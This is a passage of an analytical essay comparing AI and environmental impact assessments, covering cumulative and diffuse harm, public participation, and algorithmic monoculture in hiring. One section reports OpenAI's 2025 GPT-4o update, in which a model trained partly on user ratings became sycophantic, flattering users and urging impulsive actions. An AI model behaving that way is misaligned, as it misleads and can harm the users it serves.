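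Developers largely set their own significance thresholds. Each company defines its risk tiers, explains why it considers a given tier acceptable, and may express an estimate in a word such as "moderate". Using a word is often more honest than inventing a percentage, but verbal estimates from different companies can't be added together.

Companies also have their own frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply at each level. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, matched passages from these frameworks and related documents to the measures in a late draft of the code. The frameworks and the code have much in common. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for a developer's framework based mainly on the code and secondarily on common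 elements of company policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) is unusually explicit about which harms it leaves out. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), "net new" (people could not already cause it without frontier AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

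A slow loss of writing skill would fail the last criterion if schools could reverse it with better teaching, however many pupils it affected. It might also fail "net new", because pupils could already pay someone to write their essays. The criteria make sense for a framework about catastrophes, since a developer that tried to track every social effect might give too little attention to the risk of a pandemic. OpenAI deals with some other risks, such as political persuasion, through its other policies. But a company can still pass its most demanding review without examining its product's delayed and diffuse effects.

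### Large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, requires the broadest regular review of this kind. The requirement applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these companies must assess the systemic risks arising from the design and use of their services, including the algorithms that recommend content. The risks include effects on elections and public debate, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must also assess any feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks before launching it.

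Each assessment covers a whole service, so a platform cannot divide its recommendation system into 20 small changes and dismiss each one separately, at least in the yearly review. The company has to pay for an independent audit every year, approved researchers can request data, and the European Commission can impose fines. The national regulators' joint board also publishes a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks that platforms have reported. Someone therefore reads the assessments side by side, which is necessary for detecting cumulative harm.

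Comparing reports side by side still doesn't show the combined harm. If five platforms each report that they slightly reduce teenagers' sleep, the board can record that the problem is common. To find out how much sleep a teenager who uses all five is losing, researchers would have to follow individual teenagers rather than study each platform separately.

### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Unit | Baseline | Period | Threshold | Who checks afterwards |
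|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | One automated decision system | None set | At design and before launch, then on the department's schedule | Four bands of a points score | The department; the Treasury Board's staff oversee compliance |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | One deployer's first use of a high-risk system | None set | Planned period of use | No size set; deployer lists specific risks | The deployer; a national authority receives the results |
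| HUDERIA | One system in its setting | None set | The system's life, with repeated reviews | Assessor's rating of seriousness, reach, reversibility and probability | The organisation, unless national law adds a supervisor |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | One system and its foreseeable uses | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice | Organisation's choice | The organisation |
| EU code of practice | One general-purpose model | For some duties, a comparable model | Before release and after certain changes; 12-month outlook in framework reviews | Risk tiers that the developer defines | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office |
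| Digital Services Act | One large platform or search engine | None set | Every year and before critical new features | No size set; severity and probability | Auditors, approved researchers and the European Commission |
| OpenAI's framework | One model's capabilities | What people could do without frontier AI | Before release, and again as capabilities grow | Capability levels linked to catastrophic harm | Mainly the developer |

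The baseline column has the most gaps because most of the AI procedures, unlike an EIA, do not require a description of present conditions. A deployer can complete the EU assessment without recording, before introducing the system, how well pupils write or how often doctors catch errors. Without that record, anyone who later suspects a decline will have nothing to compare current performance with.

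The code and OpenAI's framework do have baselines, but for a different purpose. Under the code, a developer can skip some steps if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, another model that meets certain conditions. This comparison shows whether the new model is more dangerous than the reference model, but it doesn't measure how well a society that already uses the reference model is doing.

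Several of the procedures cover broad social effects, but mostly those of a single system. HUDERIA includes damage to democracy, the ISO guidance includes effects on societies, and platforms have to consider public health. This helps with diffuse harm, because assessors can count small losses to many people. To assess cumulative harm, they also have to include other organisations' systems, just as the 1978 American definition of a cumulative impact included other people's projects.

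None of the seven procedures requires this. The EU code comes closest because it covers adoption rates and wider trends. The experts who led its drafting worried that the authorities were not well placed to look across the field either. They wrote that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a unit to do so.

A legal definition alone would not be enough, since the North Carolina road statements dealt with cumulative effects only in general terms. One practical defence of the narrower AI reviews is that a school authority cannot see how often its pupils use other companies' software at home. That is a good reason not to expect the authority to work out the total alone, but the total is no less important, and a regulator or a group of schools could collect the figures.

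### What researchers found in the assessments

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) examines proposals for AI assessments alongside the history of impact assessment in other fields. Metcalf and colleagues argue that assessors construct "impacts" by choosing measurable quantities to stand for the harms people experience. The choice depends on who carries out the assessment, which experts they consult and who has the power to demand changes. Metcalf and colleagues warn that AI assessors may choose quantities that are easy for an organisation to handle but too far removed from the actual harms.

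A supplier of homework software, for example, might report how often its answers contain errors and whether the error rate differs between groups of pupils. Both figures are useful, but the error rate could fall to zero while pupils' own writing got worse, partly because flawless answers give them less reason to write their own. To measure something close to that harm, the assessor would have to test pupils' writing without the software.

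Metcalf and colleagues argue from history and concepts, so their work cannot show how often assessors make this mistake. A small experiment by Johnson and Heidari, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), gives some idea of how people use the forms. The participants were 38 university students in a course on AI and society, who took roles such as product manager or machine-learning scientist. Each team completed one of three existing assessment forms for one of two imaginary generative AI systems, and the students answered questionnaires before and after.

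The exercise changed some students' views of the risks and of how much responsibility AI experts have for dealing with them. The students also found faults common to several of the forms, and doubted whether filling them in would be a practical and effective way to foresee and prevent harm. This is mildly encouraging evidence that a form can make people think of risks they would otherwise have missed, but it is weak evidence about real reviews because the students had no product to launch and the systems were imaginary, so nobody could check their predictions.

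In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou, Bhalla and colleagues (2023) identified 38 assessment methods among 181 documents and compared their features, including purpose, scope, timeframe and techniques. They found some convergence, but no full agreement on content, structure or how to put an assessment into practice. In their view, the methods are best understood as ways to stimulate reflection and discussion.

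Reflection may be enough to identify a harm that someone on the team can imagine, such as a chatbot insulting its users, but it is much less useful for judging the size of a cumulative harm. Even the most thoughtful team could not work out the loss of salmon on a dammed river without figures for every dam.

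## Who is heard and what gets studied

Analysts collect figures for every dam on a river only if someone decides that the review needs them. In an EIA, the law may require the figures or the analysts may think of them. Otherwise, a participant in scoping or consultation has to ask. Scoping and consultation therefore help determine which harms specialists spend time and money studying. In some reviews, stakeholders also help decide where an ecological threshold lies.

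Americans have usually had two chances to ask that a harm be studied in a federal environmental impact statement (EIS). The first comes at the start. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Ways to get involved* explains that an agency beginning a full EIS must publish a notice asking for comments, though any further public role in scoping depends on the project. The second comes when the agency publishes a draft, but that chance may be disappearing in places. *Writing the Public Out of Public Lands*, from the advocacy newsletter More Than Just Parks, reports that the Department of the Interior made draft statements optional in February 2026.

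It matters more that someone raises an issue than how many people do. *Public Comments: How to Make Yours Count*, by PEER, an American campaign group for public employees, explains that an agency has to respond to issues. If one letter raises five issues, the agency must give five responses, whereas a hundred letters about the same issue add little to the first. *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology* describes a similar duty in chemical regulation, where federal agencies must respond to every unique, fact-based comment. So one person can get a harm into a review, as long as someone has the facts and hears about the project in time.

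### Why people who each lose a little stay silent

Suppose five firms want to build a power station together. It would be worth $200,000 to each of them, or $1 million in total. Its smoke would cost each of a million people downwind $2 in cleaning and minor illness, or $2 million in total, so the project would do twice as much harm as good.

If a resident needs an hour to read the report and write to the authority, and values that hour at $20, writing isn't worthwhile even if the letter is certain to stop the project, because stopping it is worth only $2 to each resident. The residents would do better to pay ten cents each towards a $100,000 study of the smoke. If the study stopped the power station, each would be $1.90 better off. But a resident who refused to pay would be $2 better off, and the study could go ahead without that person's ten cents. Every resident has the same reason to refuse,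 so the study may never happen.

By contrast, any one of the five firms could spend $50,000 on lobbying and come out ahead on average if this raised the chance of approval by more than 25 percentage points. The firms could also agree over the phone to split the cost.

The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people in a large interest group will not usually act for their common benefit, even if they all agree on what it is, because each of them gets the benefit whether or not they contribute, and no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. Olson called consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers in the United States "forgotten groups" who suffer in silence.

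Olson allowed for two exceptions. Small groups can bargain among themselves, as the five firms do. Large groups can succeed if they have "selective incentives", meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. According to Olson's encyclopedia entry *Collective Action* (2008 edition), farm organisations in the United States and elsewhere get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates farmers receive from cooperatives and insurers. People who breathe the same smoke have no similar arrangement to bring them into a group.

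However, large groups often do act. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, cite research in which the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of demonstrations and other disturbances on American campuses. They point out that winning a law or a ruling usually costs the same however many people benefit. A study of the smoke costs $100,000 whether the smoke reaches a thousand people or a million, and the larger group is more likely to include someone able and willing to pay for it.

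Their reasoning can be put in a formula. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of being willing and able to do the job alone, the chance that there is at least one such person among them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is 0.1 percent in a town of 1,000 people, 63 percent among a million people, and over 99 percent among five million.

A serious objection to using Olson's theory to explain gaps in impact reviews is that an agency has to answer an issue even if only one person, such as a retired chemist, raises it. Campaigners can also make it easier to take part, for instance by supplying a form letter that takes a minute to sign. The website for the EIS on the Resolution copper mine in Arizona has a *Scoping Comments Tracker* that lists 133,663 comments. In his 1971 appendix to the book, Olson accepted as a useful insight that "political entrepreneurs",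 leaders who gain something from organising others, may obtain benefits for groups that cannot organise themselves.

*Assessing project approval procedures as formalised forms of public participation* reports that nobody took part in 71.8 percent of the German permit procedures for industrial plants that authorities had opened to the public. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the state with the most such plants, the public took part in only 1.85 percent of all permit procedures under the main pollution law, including those that authorities never opened to the public. In some cases, presumably nobody had anything to object to. But in a different type of procedure, for planning permission, officially recognised environmental organisations took part in 85 to 90 percent of cases. Standing organisations evidently take part much more reliably than individuals do.

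Olson's argument therefore seems to explain who can afford evidence better than it explains whether anybody will complain. A resident can mention smoke in a letter for almost nothing, but showing that the smoke costs a million people $2 each takes a study, and only the five firms have an obvious reason to commission one.

### People who cannot speak up

The formula also shows that if *p* is zero, the chance that someone will speak up is zero, however large the group. *p* is zero for people whom the project has not yet affected and who do not expect it to affect them, and for people who do not know that it already affects them.

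A family that will move beside a stream in 20 years has no reason to read the report on a mine upstream, and some of its members may not be born yet. Benefit claimants who receive incomplete answers from a chatbot may blame themselves for filling in a form wrongly. Raising the loss from $2 to $200,000 would bring many of the power station's neighbours to a hearing, but it wouldn't bring a family or claimants who didn't know they stood to lose anything.

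Cumulative harm often leaves people half-informed. Anglers may know that salmon are declining without knowing how much the next dam would add to the decline. They can ask the agency to study this, but they are unlikely to have the fish counts for the other 19 dams.

People are probably less likely to notice harm from software than harm from dams, which are visible. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, argue that developers largely monopolize information about how their systems work. Developers also have a reason not to look for harm, since a company can be liable for failing to act on a danger it knows about. Because American courts mostly deal with injuries to particular people, victims find it hard to act as a group. Robert Williams could sue the Detroit police over their use of facial recognition because they had wrongly arrested him. Metcalf and colleagues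 say there is no legal way to demand that an authority reject the biased training data itself, although many people share the risk it creates.

### Whether comments change the review

*How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?* (Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa, 2019) reviews evidence that organised interests are more common among commenters and get better answers, as would be expected if they dominate consultation. Earlier research on comments to government found that businesses were overrepresented and individual citizens underrepresented. In American environmental reviews, agencies were more likely to give a substantive response to an organised group than to a single resident, and more than half of all comments received barely any acknowledgement. The paper also cites studies in which plans made with stakeholders were less likely to overlook important environmental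 concerns, so participation can improve a review even if it is unequal.

Their own study asked whether public comments on a draft EIS, typically accepted for 45 days, change the final version. They used the drafts, comments and final texts for 27 water and energy projects in California with final statements from 2012 to 2017. They trained a neural network to label every sentence by topic. The seven topics were water, air, biodiversity, habitat, appearance and noise, social and cultural resources, and climate change. They could then compare the share of attention each topic received at each stage.

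Commenters and agencies often emphasised different topics, but the agencies' emphasis hardly changed between the draft and final statements. Ulibarri and colleagues could not distinguish the change from zero for any of the seven topics. The median final statement was 23 pages longer than its draft, but the extra pages evidently did not shift the balance towards the topics the public had written about.

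Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, reached seemingly the opposite conclusion. They examined 108 EIS processes over 22 years and found that comments had substantively altered the decision in 62 percent of them. When agencies changed the alternatives, the versions of a project that an EIS compares, they credited public comments 88 percent of the time. Agencies changed their plans for reducing damage in 45 cases and credited comments in every one.

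Both results can be true because the two teams measured different things. Suppose a draft has 200 sentences about salmon, the public objects to the expected losses, and the agency adds a fish ladder to the plan. The final version might still have about 200 sentences on the subject. Stava and colleagues would count the ladder as a change made to reduce damage, while Ulibarri and colleagues would detect no change.

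Even a new harm might barely show up in the Californian figures. The median statement had 5,447 sentences, and on average about 36 percent of sentences concerned one of the seven topics. If an agency added 20 sentences about a harm it had ignored, that topic's share would rise by one percentage point at most. Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that an agency could reverse its conclusion without changing the number of words, though they noticed no reversals in the cases they read by hand. They also note that the public may have influenced the review earlier, during scoping, in which case the draft would already reflect that influence.

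The 62 percent figure has a different weakness because it depends on the agencies' own explanations. Agencies have to respond to comments, and they look better if they can say they listened. Some of the changes they credited to the public might have happened anyway, and many may have been small. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important federal regulations, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when they wanted a substantive change.

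Comments probably often change the details of American projects but rarely change what the reviews cover. Neither team, however, recorded whether the harms raised in the comments were diffuse. The changes Stava and colleagues counted could all have come from neighbours who wanted a road moved away from their homes, or all from people worried about air pollution across a region.

In the Californian study, climate change, a very diffuse harm, received less attention than most other topics in the drafts, the comments and the final statements. This is consistent with nobody in particular speaking for the climate. However, the labels covered subjects such as drought and wildfire whether or not the project contributed to them, and there is no agreed standard for how much of an EIS should be about climate change.

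A better test could borrow from *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, which follows campaigns about federal policies. If a draft omits a concern, activists raise it in comments, and the final text addresses it, the comments probably made a difference. For diffuse harms, researchers would also need independent specialists to list the harms that each draft should have covered, because the comments can't reveal a harm that nobody mentioned. If commenters raised local harms from that list much more often than diffuse ones of similar total size, the theory would have real support.

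### When the absent people would gain

So far, the people missing from the hearing have been victims, but people who would benefit can be missing too. Suppose a company wants to build 200 flats beside a row of 40 houses. The owners of the houses know they would lose some light and parking. The 400 people who would eventually move into the flats don't know that yet, and most may live in another town.

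Olson noticed the same imbalance in industries and professions that keep newcomers out. The people who would profit from getting in almost always lack the means to organise. In the housing case, the company partly speaks for would-be tenants, since it expects them to pay rent. It has much less reason to mention that more flats might slightly lower rents for everybody else in the city, because that benefit is diffuse and comes at a cost to landlords.

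A review that concentrates on what its participants raise may therefore study the shade on 40 gardens in detail and barely cover the shortage of homes. *Stakeholders' manipulation of Environmental Impact Assessment* (Enríquez-de-Salamanca, 2017) makes the related point that people usually accuse developers of manipulating EIAs, but any stakeholder may try it. AI reviews could be skewed in the same way. If a benefits office wanted a chatbot that would save a million claimants ten minutes each, the few hundred call-centre staff who might lose their jobs would have far more reason to take part in the assessment than the claimants.

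Reviews that rely on stakeholders give too much weight to effects, good or bad, that fall heavily on a few people who know about them. They can therefore be too lenient or too strict. Giving objectors more power would help the people downwind of the power station, but it could make matters worse for the future tenants.

### When users' approval replaces consultation

AI developers rarely hold hearings before they release a model. The nearest equivalent is often a trial on a sample of users, whose reactions help the company decide whether to go ahead. This largely avoids the problem that hearings are hard to take part in. A user can object with one click, and the company can learn from how people use the product even if they never click. In April 2025, though, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, a ChatGPT model, partly because trial users liked it, and had to withdraw it within days.

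OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested models before release. Sycophancy here means trying to please the user, including by validating doubts, fuelling anger or urging impulsive actions. OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of the model's personality. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it felt to use. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares reactions to two versions of a product. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers, and how they used the model.

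The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in the release process measured it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

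The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call".

Users' approval had influenced the update twice. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, which pushed the model towards answers that users liked, and then looked at the same kind of rating in the trial. The update was also a small example of a cumulative effect within a single product. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

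Many people in the trial probably could not have noticed anything wrong, although they were free to object. Someone praised for a rash plan may give the response a thumbs-up and regret the plan two months later. A relative who is also harmed by the plan may never have used ChatGPT. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The problem may be general, since users have also given higher ratings to chats with more potential to disempower them.

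This is one case, reported by the company responsible, and OpenAI gives no figures for the trial or for any harm that followed. It also shows that listening to users can work, since their feedback was among the signals that revealed the problem within two days of the full release. By then many more people could notice it, because 500 million were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But the flattery was easy to notice. If an update made pupils slightly worse at writing on their own, they would be unlikely to report it within two days, and their ratings might well go up.

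### Remedies for unequal participation

One remedy is a panel of randomly chosen residents. An authority could pick 100 people, pay them for their time and ask them what the review should study. Payment would compensate them for the lost hour, and random selection would stop the five firms from filling the seats. If the smoke reached nine residents in ten, about 90 panel members would have a reason to care about it.

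That would not help if nobody knew that the smoke was harmful, and a panel cannot include people who are not yet born. It can also miss small minorities: if a harm fell on one resident in 1,000, about 90 percent of such panels would include no victims. None of the studies described above tested panels, but panels look better suited to weighing effects than to discovering them. Once analysts have estimated that a million people would lose $2 each and five firms would gain $200,000 each, a panel member with at most $2 at stake is well placed to judge whether the exchange is fair.

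Someone would still have to act on the panel's advice. In *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, Rakova and Dobbe (2023) want audits of algorithms to draw on a wider range of people and knowledge. But they also cite a survey of 189 people in or near the auditing field, who named lack of support for audits and lack of enforcement powers as their biggest challenges.

A funded public advocate would be an organisation or official with a budget to speak for people who do not take part. In the power station example, the advocate could commission the $100,000 study, which would cost 5 percent of the harm at stake. The German environmental organisations took part, which is encouraging evidence that a standing body will, though it doesn't prove that they raised diffuse harms. In a newspaper article about their results, Stava, Emerson and colleagues warn that the current trend in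 the United States is to limit the time for comments, so people will have to organise quickly to have any influence. An existing body can do that much more easily than a million strangers.

An advocate needs access to information as well as money. Metcalf and colleagues propose that the public should have the right to see AI impact assessments and contest them, in court if necessary. A consumer organisation with those rights could have asked OpenAI why none of its release tests covered a risk that its staff had been discussing. The advocate's own bias is a harder problem. An organisation devoted to rivers may have little interest in future tenants, so the advocate would also have to represent people who stand to gain from a project.

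The remaining remedy is a list of effects that every review must cover, whether or not anyone has raised them. The European Union already has such a list for EIAs. Of the three remedies, only this one could protect people who are absent or unaware without someone speaking for them in each case. OpenAI took a similar step after the GPT‑4o episode, when it began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also undertook to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. Another planned change, an extra trial phase for volunteers in some cases, would bring in more opinions but miss the same kinds of problems as the existing trial.

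A list of topics is not enough by itself. The US rules that once applied to every federal agency required agencies to consider health and cumulative effects, but *Community, State, and Federal Approaches to Cumulative Risk Assessment* notes that neither the rules nor the available guidance identified specific methods for analysing these effects. Such a requirement would be expected to produce vague statements like those for the North Carolina roads. For a homework assistant, a requirement to cover "effects on learning" would probably lead to a paragraph of general remarks. It would be more useful to require the results of a writing test that pupils take without the software, before they start using it and again a year later.

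If a regulator could adopt only one of these remedies, a short list of harms, each with a required measurement, would probably do the most to catch diffuse and delayed harms. It would cost less than an advocate in every review and would not depend on who turned up. But the list can only contain harms that someone has already recognised, as OpenAI had with sycophancy. Finding new ones would still take people with the time and money to look, so there is good reason to fund an advocate too and let it propose additions.

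## Judging one project at a time

A review can cover the right harm, forecast it accurately and still mislead the authority, because it covers only one project. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called the general problem the "tyranny of small decisions". His example, retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. The train was the only reliable way to reach the town in any weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The railway didn't earn enough to continue and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its commuters.

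Each traveller had decided only how to make one journey. Suppose the line was losing $200,000 a year, and 10,000 residents would each have paid $30 a year to be sure of a train in a snowstorm. Keeping the line would have been worth $300,000 a year to them, but they could not express that by buying tickets in good weather. As Kahn put it, if a hundred consumers each choose x, the result is in effect a market decision for a hundred times x, and they might have voted against that total.

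Odum (1982) applied the idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Almost half of the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of conversions of small tracts, though no official ever decided to halve the marshes. In Florida, people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one at a time, which left the Everglades with less water, worse droughts and hotter fires.

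Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes, but he cited no survey. The people who profited from filling a marsh were not always the ones who lost by it, so a vote might have gone either way. Nearly all of the marsh losses came before NEPA, so they are evidence about small decisions, not about reviews. A review is supposed to supply the large decision that was missing, but if officials had reviewed each tract separately, they might have made the same small decisions.

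### How small losses compound

If each project removes a share *s* of whatever is left, *n* projects leave (1 − *s*)^*n* of the original amount. Fifty projects that each remove 1 percent leave 0.99^50, or about 61 percent, a loss of about 39 percent. The table gives the total loss for other cases.

| Loss from each project | 5 projects | 20 projects | 50 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
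| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

The formula assumes that nothing recovers. If a forest grows back between one clearing and the next, the loss is smaller. The loss is larger if each project takes 1 percent of the original amount rather than 1 percent of what remains. For example, if companies hold fifty permits, each for a fixed volume equal to 1 percent of a river's original flow, together they take half the flow.

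A stricter significance threshold for each project would be hard to set and enforce. To keep the total loss from 50 projects below 5 percent, reviewers would have to object to any project that removed more than about 0.1 percent, and few fish counts could detect so small a change. Nobody knows in advance how many projects there will be, either, and if there are only three, the strict threshold would hold up projects that did almost no harm.

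The same arithmetic can make reviewers too strict. Suppose 50 wind farms would each cut a country's emissions by 0.2 percent and each spoil a view. A reviewer who considers each cut negligible might reject all 50 to protect the views, and the country would miss a 10 percent cut in emissions.

### Two harmless projects on one stream

In these examples each project does a little harm, but some projects do harm only in combination with others. In one case from the Canadian debate about cumulative effects, the fish in a stream can tolerate the loss of up to 70 percent of its flow in dry periods. One project would take 40 percent of the flow and another 35 percent. Either project alone would have no detectable effect on the fish, but together they would take 75 percent and devastate them.

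Adding up the harms that the two reviews predict would not reveal this, because both reviews correctly predict no harm to the fish. The analysts would have to add up the withdrawals first and then work out what the total does to the fish. *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways* (Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker, 2017) reports that reviewers commonly first ask whether a project by itself would have a significant effect, and if it wouldn't, they ignore its possible cumulative effects. Anyone who followed that order would approve both projects on the stream. The paper argues that reviewers should presume every effect is cumulative unless someone convincingly shows otherwise.

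The second reviewer might miss the danger even after visiting the stream. With the first project running, 60 percent of the original flow remains. The second project would withdraw 35 percent of the original flow, which is 58 percent of what remains. A reviewer who compared that 58 percent with the 70 percent limit would approve the project, because they mistakenly used the reduced flow as the baseline instead of the original flow.

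All of this assumes that someone knows the limit is 70 percent. For most valued components, nobody knows the limit, and the research to find it usually needs more time and a larger area than one applicant's review covers. Reviewers sometimes ask stakeholders how much change they would accept instead. Canadian critics of this practice concede that it might work for social and cultural valued components. For a quiet village square, for example, what the villagers would tolerate is a large part of what reviewers need to know.

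The amount of water a fish population can survive losing does not depend on what people agree to. If the farmers, the anglers and the two companies settle on 80 percent as a fair compromise, the fish will still die when withdrawals pass 70 percent. The critics add that a threshold chosen this way often marks the point at which the public becomes alarmed enough to demand action. That is a poor guide to a decline of 1 percent at a time, because no single step is alarming. Consultation is useful once biologists have estimated the limit. If they can only narrow it to between 60 and 80 percent, it is reasonable to ask the people who depend on the stream how much risk they want to take.

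### Staying under the threshold

Significance thresholds also affect what applicants propose. In the United States, an agency that expects no significant effects doesn't have to produce a full environmental impact statement, which takes far more time and money than a short environmental assessment. Applicants therefore have a strong reason to change a project until its predicted effects fall just below the threshold.

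Gerrard, who takes a fairly favourable view of NEPA, describes applicants doing this. His rough figures are 250 full statements and 20,000 shorter assessments a year. Applicants rely on the "mitigated" finding of no significant impact, in which the agency concludes that extra protective measures will bring the effects below the threshold. *Perspectives on NEPA*, a law journal article, points out that NEPA's rules do not require agencies to carry out these measures, but that courts have encouraged them to do so, in a "somewhat backhanded way", by accepting such findings.

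Trimming a project to get it under the threshold does some good. Suppose the threshold is a 5 percent loss of salmon, and each of 20 planned dams would cause a 6 percent loss among the fish that reach it. If all 20 companies add better screens and cut the loss to 4.9 percent, 37 percent of the salmon will get past all the dams instead of 29 percent. But nearly two-thirds of the run is still lost, and none of the dams now needs a full statement, in which someone might have asked about the other 19. A company that could cut the salmon loss at its dam to 1 percent for a little more money also has no reason to do so.

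Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions creates a similar incentive. If a department's system scores just over 50 percent, a small redesign could bring it down a level, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision.

### What reviewers write about other projects

None of this would matter much if the short assessments took the other dams into account. American agencies were supposed to consider cumulative effects when deciding whether a project needed a full statement. For *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments*, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Miami University read 89 short assessments to see whether agencies had done so. Only 35 (39 percent) mentioned cumulative impacts. Eight of those declared that there were none, and another five dismissed a possible cumulative impact as insignificant, all without evidence. So at most 22 of the 89, or a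 quarter, can have given evidence for their conclusions about cumulative impacts. Agencies that listed other projects often listed only those of the same type, usually from their own area of responsibility. In the salmon example, that would mean counting the other dams but leaving out the farms and factories that also harm the fish.

*Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments* (Burris, Knox and colleagues, 1997) reports a similar result from 30 assessments of various types of project. Only 14 used the term "cumulative impacts", and they typically discussed these impacts qualitatively, with no clear boundaries in space or time and no stated method.

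Leaving out cumulative effects isn't always an error, since a small project in an isolated place may have none to report. Burris and colleagues would have accepted a statement that the agency had considered such effects and found them insignificant. But an omission at this stage has large consequences, because the short assessment determines whether anyone writes a longer one. If between 53 and 61 percent of assessments still left out cumulative effects, as in these two samples, that would be more than 10,000 of Gerrard's 20,000 assessments a year.

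Full statements are better, but by less than their length might suggest. *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements*, a review of 33 American statements, found that agencies had improved since 1990 but remained inconsistent. An evaluation of 12 Canadian documents, some from major public reviews, found inadequate scoping, weak analysis, and little difference between the part on cumulative impacts and an ordinary EIA.

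Sinclair and his co-authors write that, at one extreme, assessors treat cumulative effects as a legal formality, giving them a separate and usually short chapter that invariably concludes any such effects will be insignificant. They name two Canadian examples and say they could have named many more, but they acknowledge that practice varies and that a few assessments, such as the one for the Cheviot coal mine in Alberta, did parts of the job well. Their judgment rests on the literature and decades of professional experience rather than a count, but it agrees with the counts. *The Scope and Focus of Cumulative Effects and Regional Assessment* also reports that cumulative effects assessment has met with more criticism than praise in Canada and abroad.

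The American counts are about 30 years old, so they can't show how agencies perform today. But a lack of numerical methods does not seem to explain the poor record they describe. *Cumulative effects assessment* (2016), a literature review, concludes that such methods are largely available and that the biggest problems are not scientific. Practitioners have no objective rules for deciding how large an area or how long a period an assessment must cover.

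The applicant is also poorly placed to assess cumulative harm. A company planning a dam knows its own design, but its competitors may keep their plans confidential, and it gains nothing from discovering that the river can take little more development. Sinclair and colleagues argue that government agencies should have a clear legal duty to supply the missing information, ideally from regional assessments completed before the applicant starts work.

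### Five employers and one hiring model

Suppose five employers use software to screen job applications, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10 percent of good applicants. Each employer's AI impact assessment reports that figure correctly. If the five programs make errors independently, the chance that a good applicant who tries all five will be rejected by all of them is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If all five employers use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in ten, but the assessments would report the same 10 percent figure in both cases.

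Among 100,000 good applicants who apply to all five employers, both arrangements also produce the same number of wrongful rejections, 50,000. When the errors are independent, about 59,000 people suffer none and one suffers all five. When the employers share a model, 90,000 suffer none and 10,000 suffer all five. The shared model spares more people entirely, but it is probably worse for applicants as a group. Most people need only one job, so someone who loses two chances out of five is much better off than someone who loses all five.

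Many employers buy screening from the same few suppliers, partly because few can afford to build their own systems. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that more than 60 percent of the 100 largest American companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies use one screening service. A supplier may build a different model for each customer or job, so these organizations don't necessarily share a model. But *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesizes that systems will produce more uniform outcomes even if they share only some of their components.

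Employers can also lose from sharing a ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models firms that take turns to hire their favourite remaining candidate, using either their own judgement or a more accurate shared ranking. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises the main result: firms using the shared ranking may hire weaker people than if each had used its own, less accurate method. Independent methods make different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one firm overlooks can still be hired by the next. As with Ithaca's travellers, all the firms could end up worse off even though each had sensibly chosen the more accurate tool.

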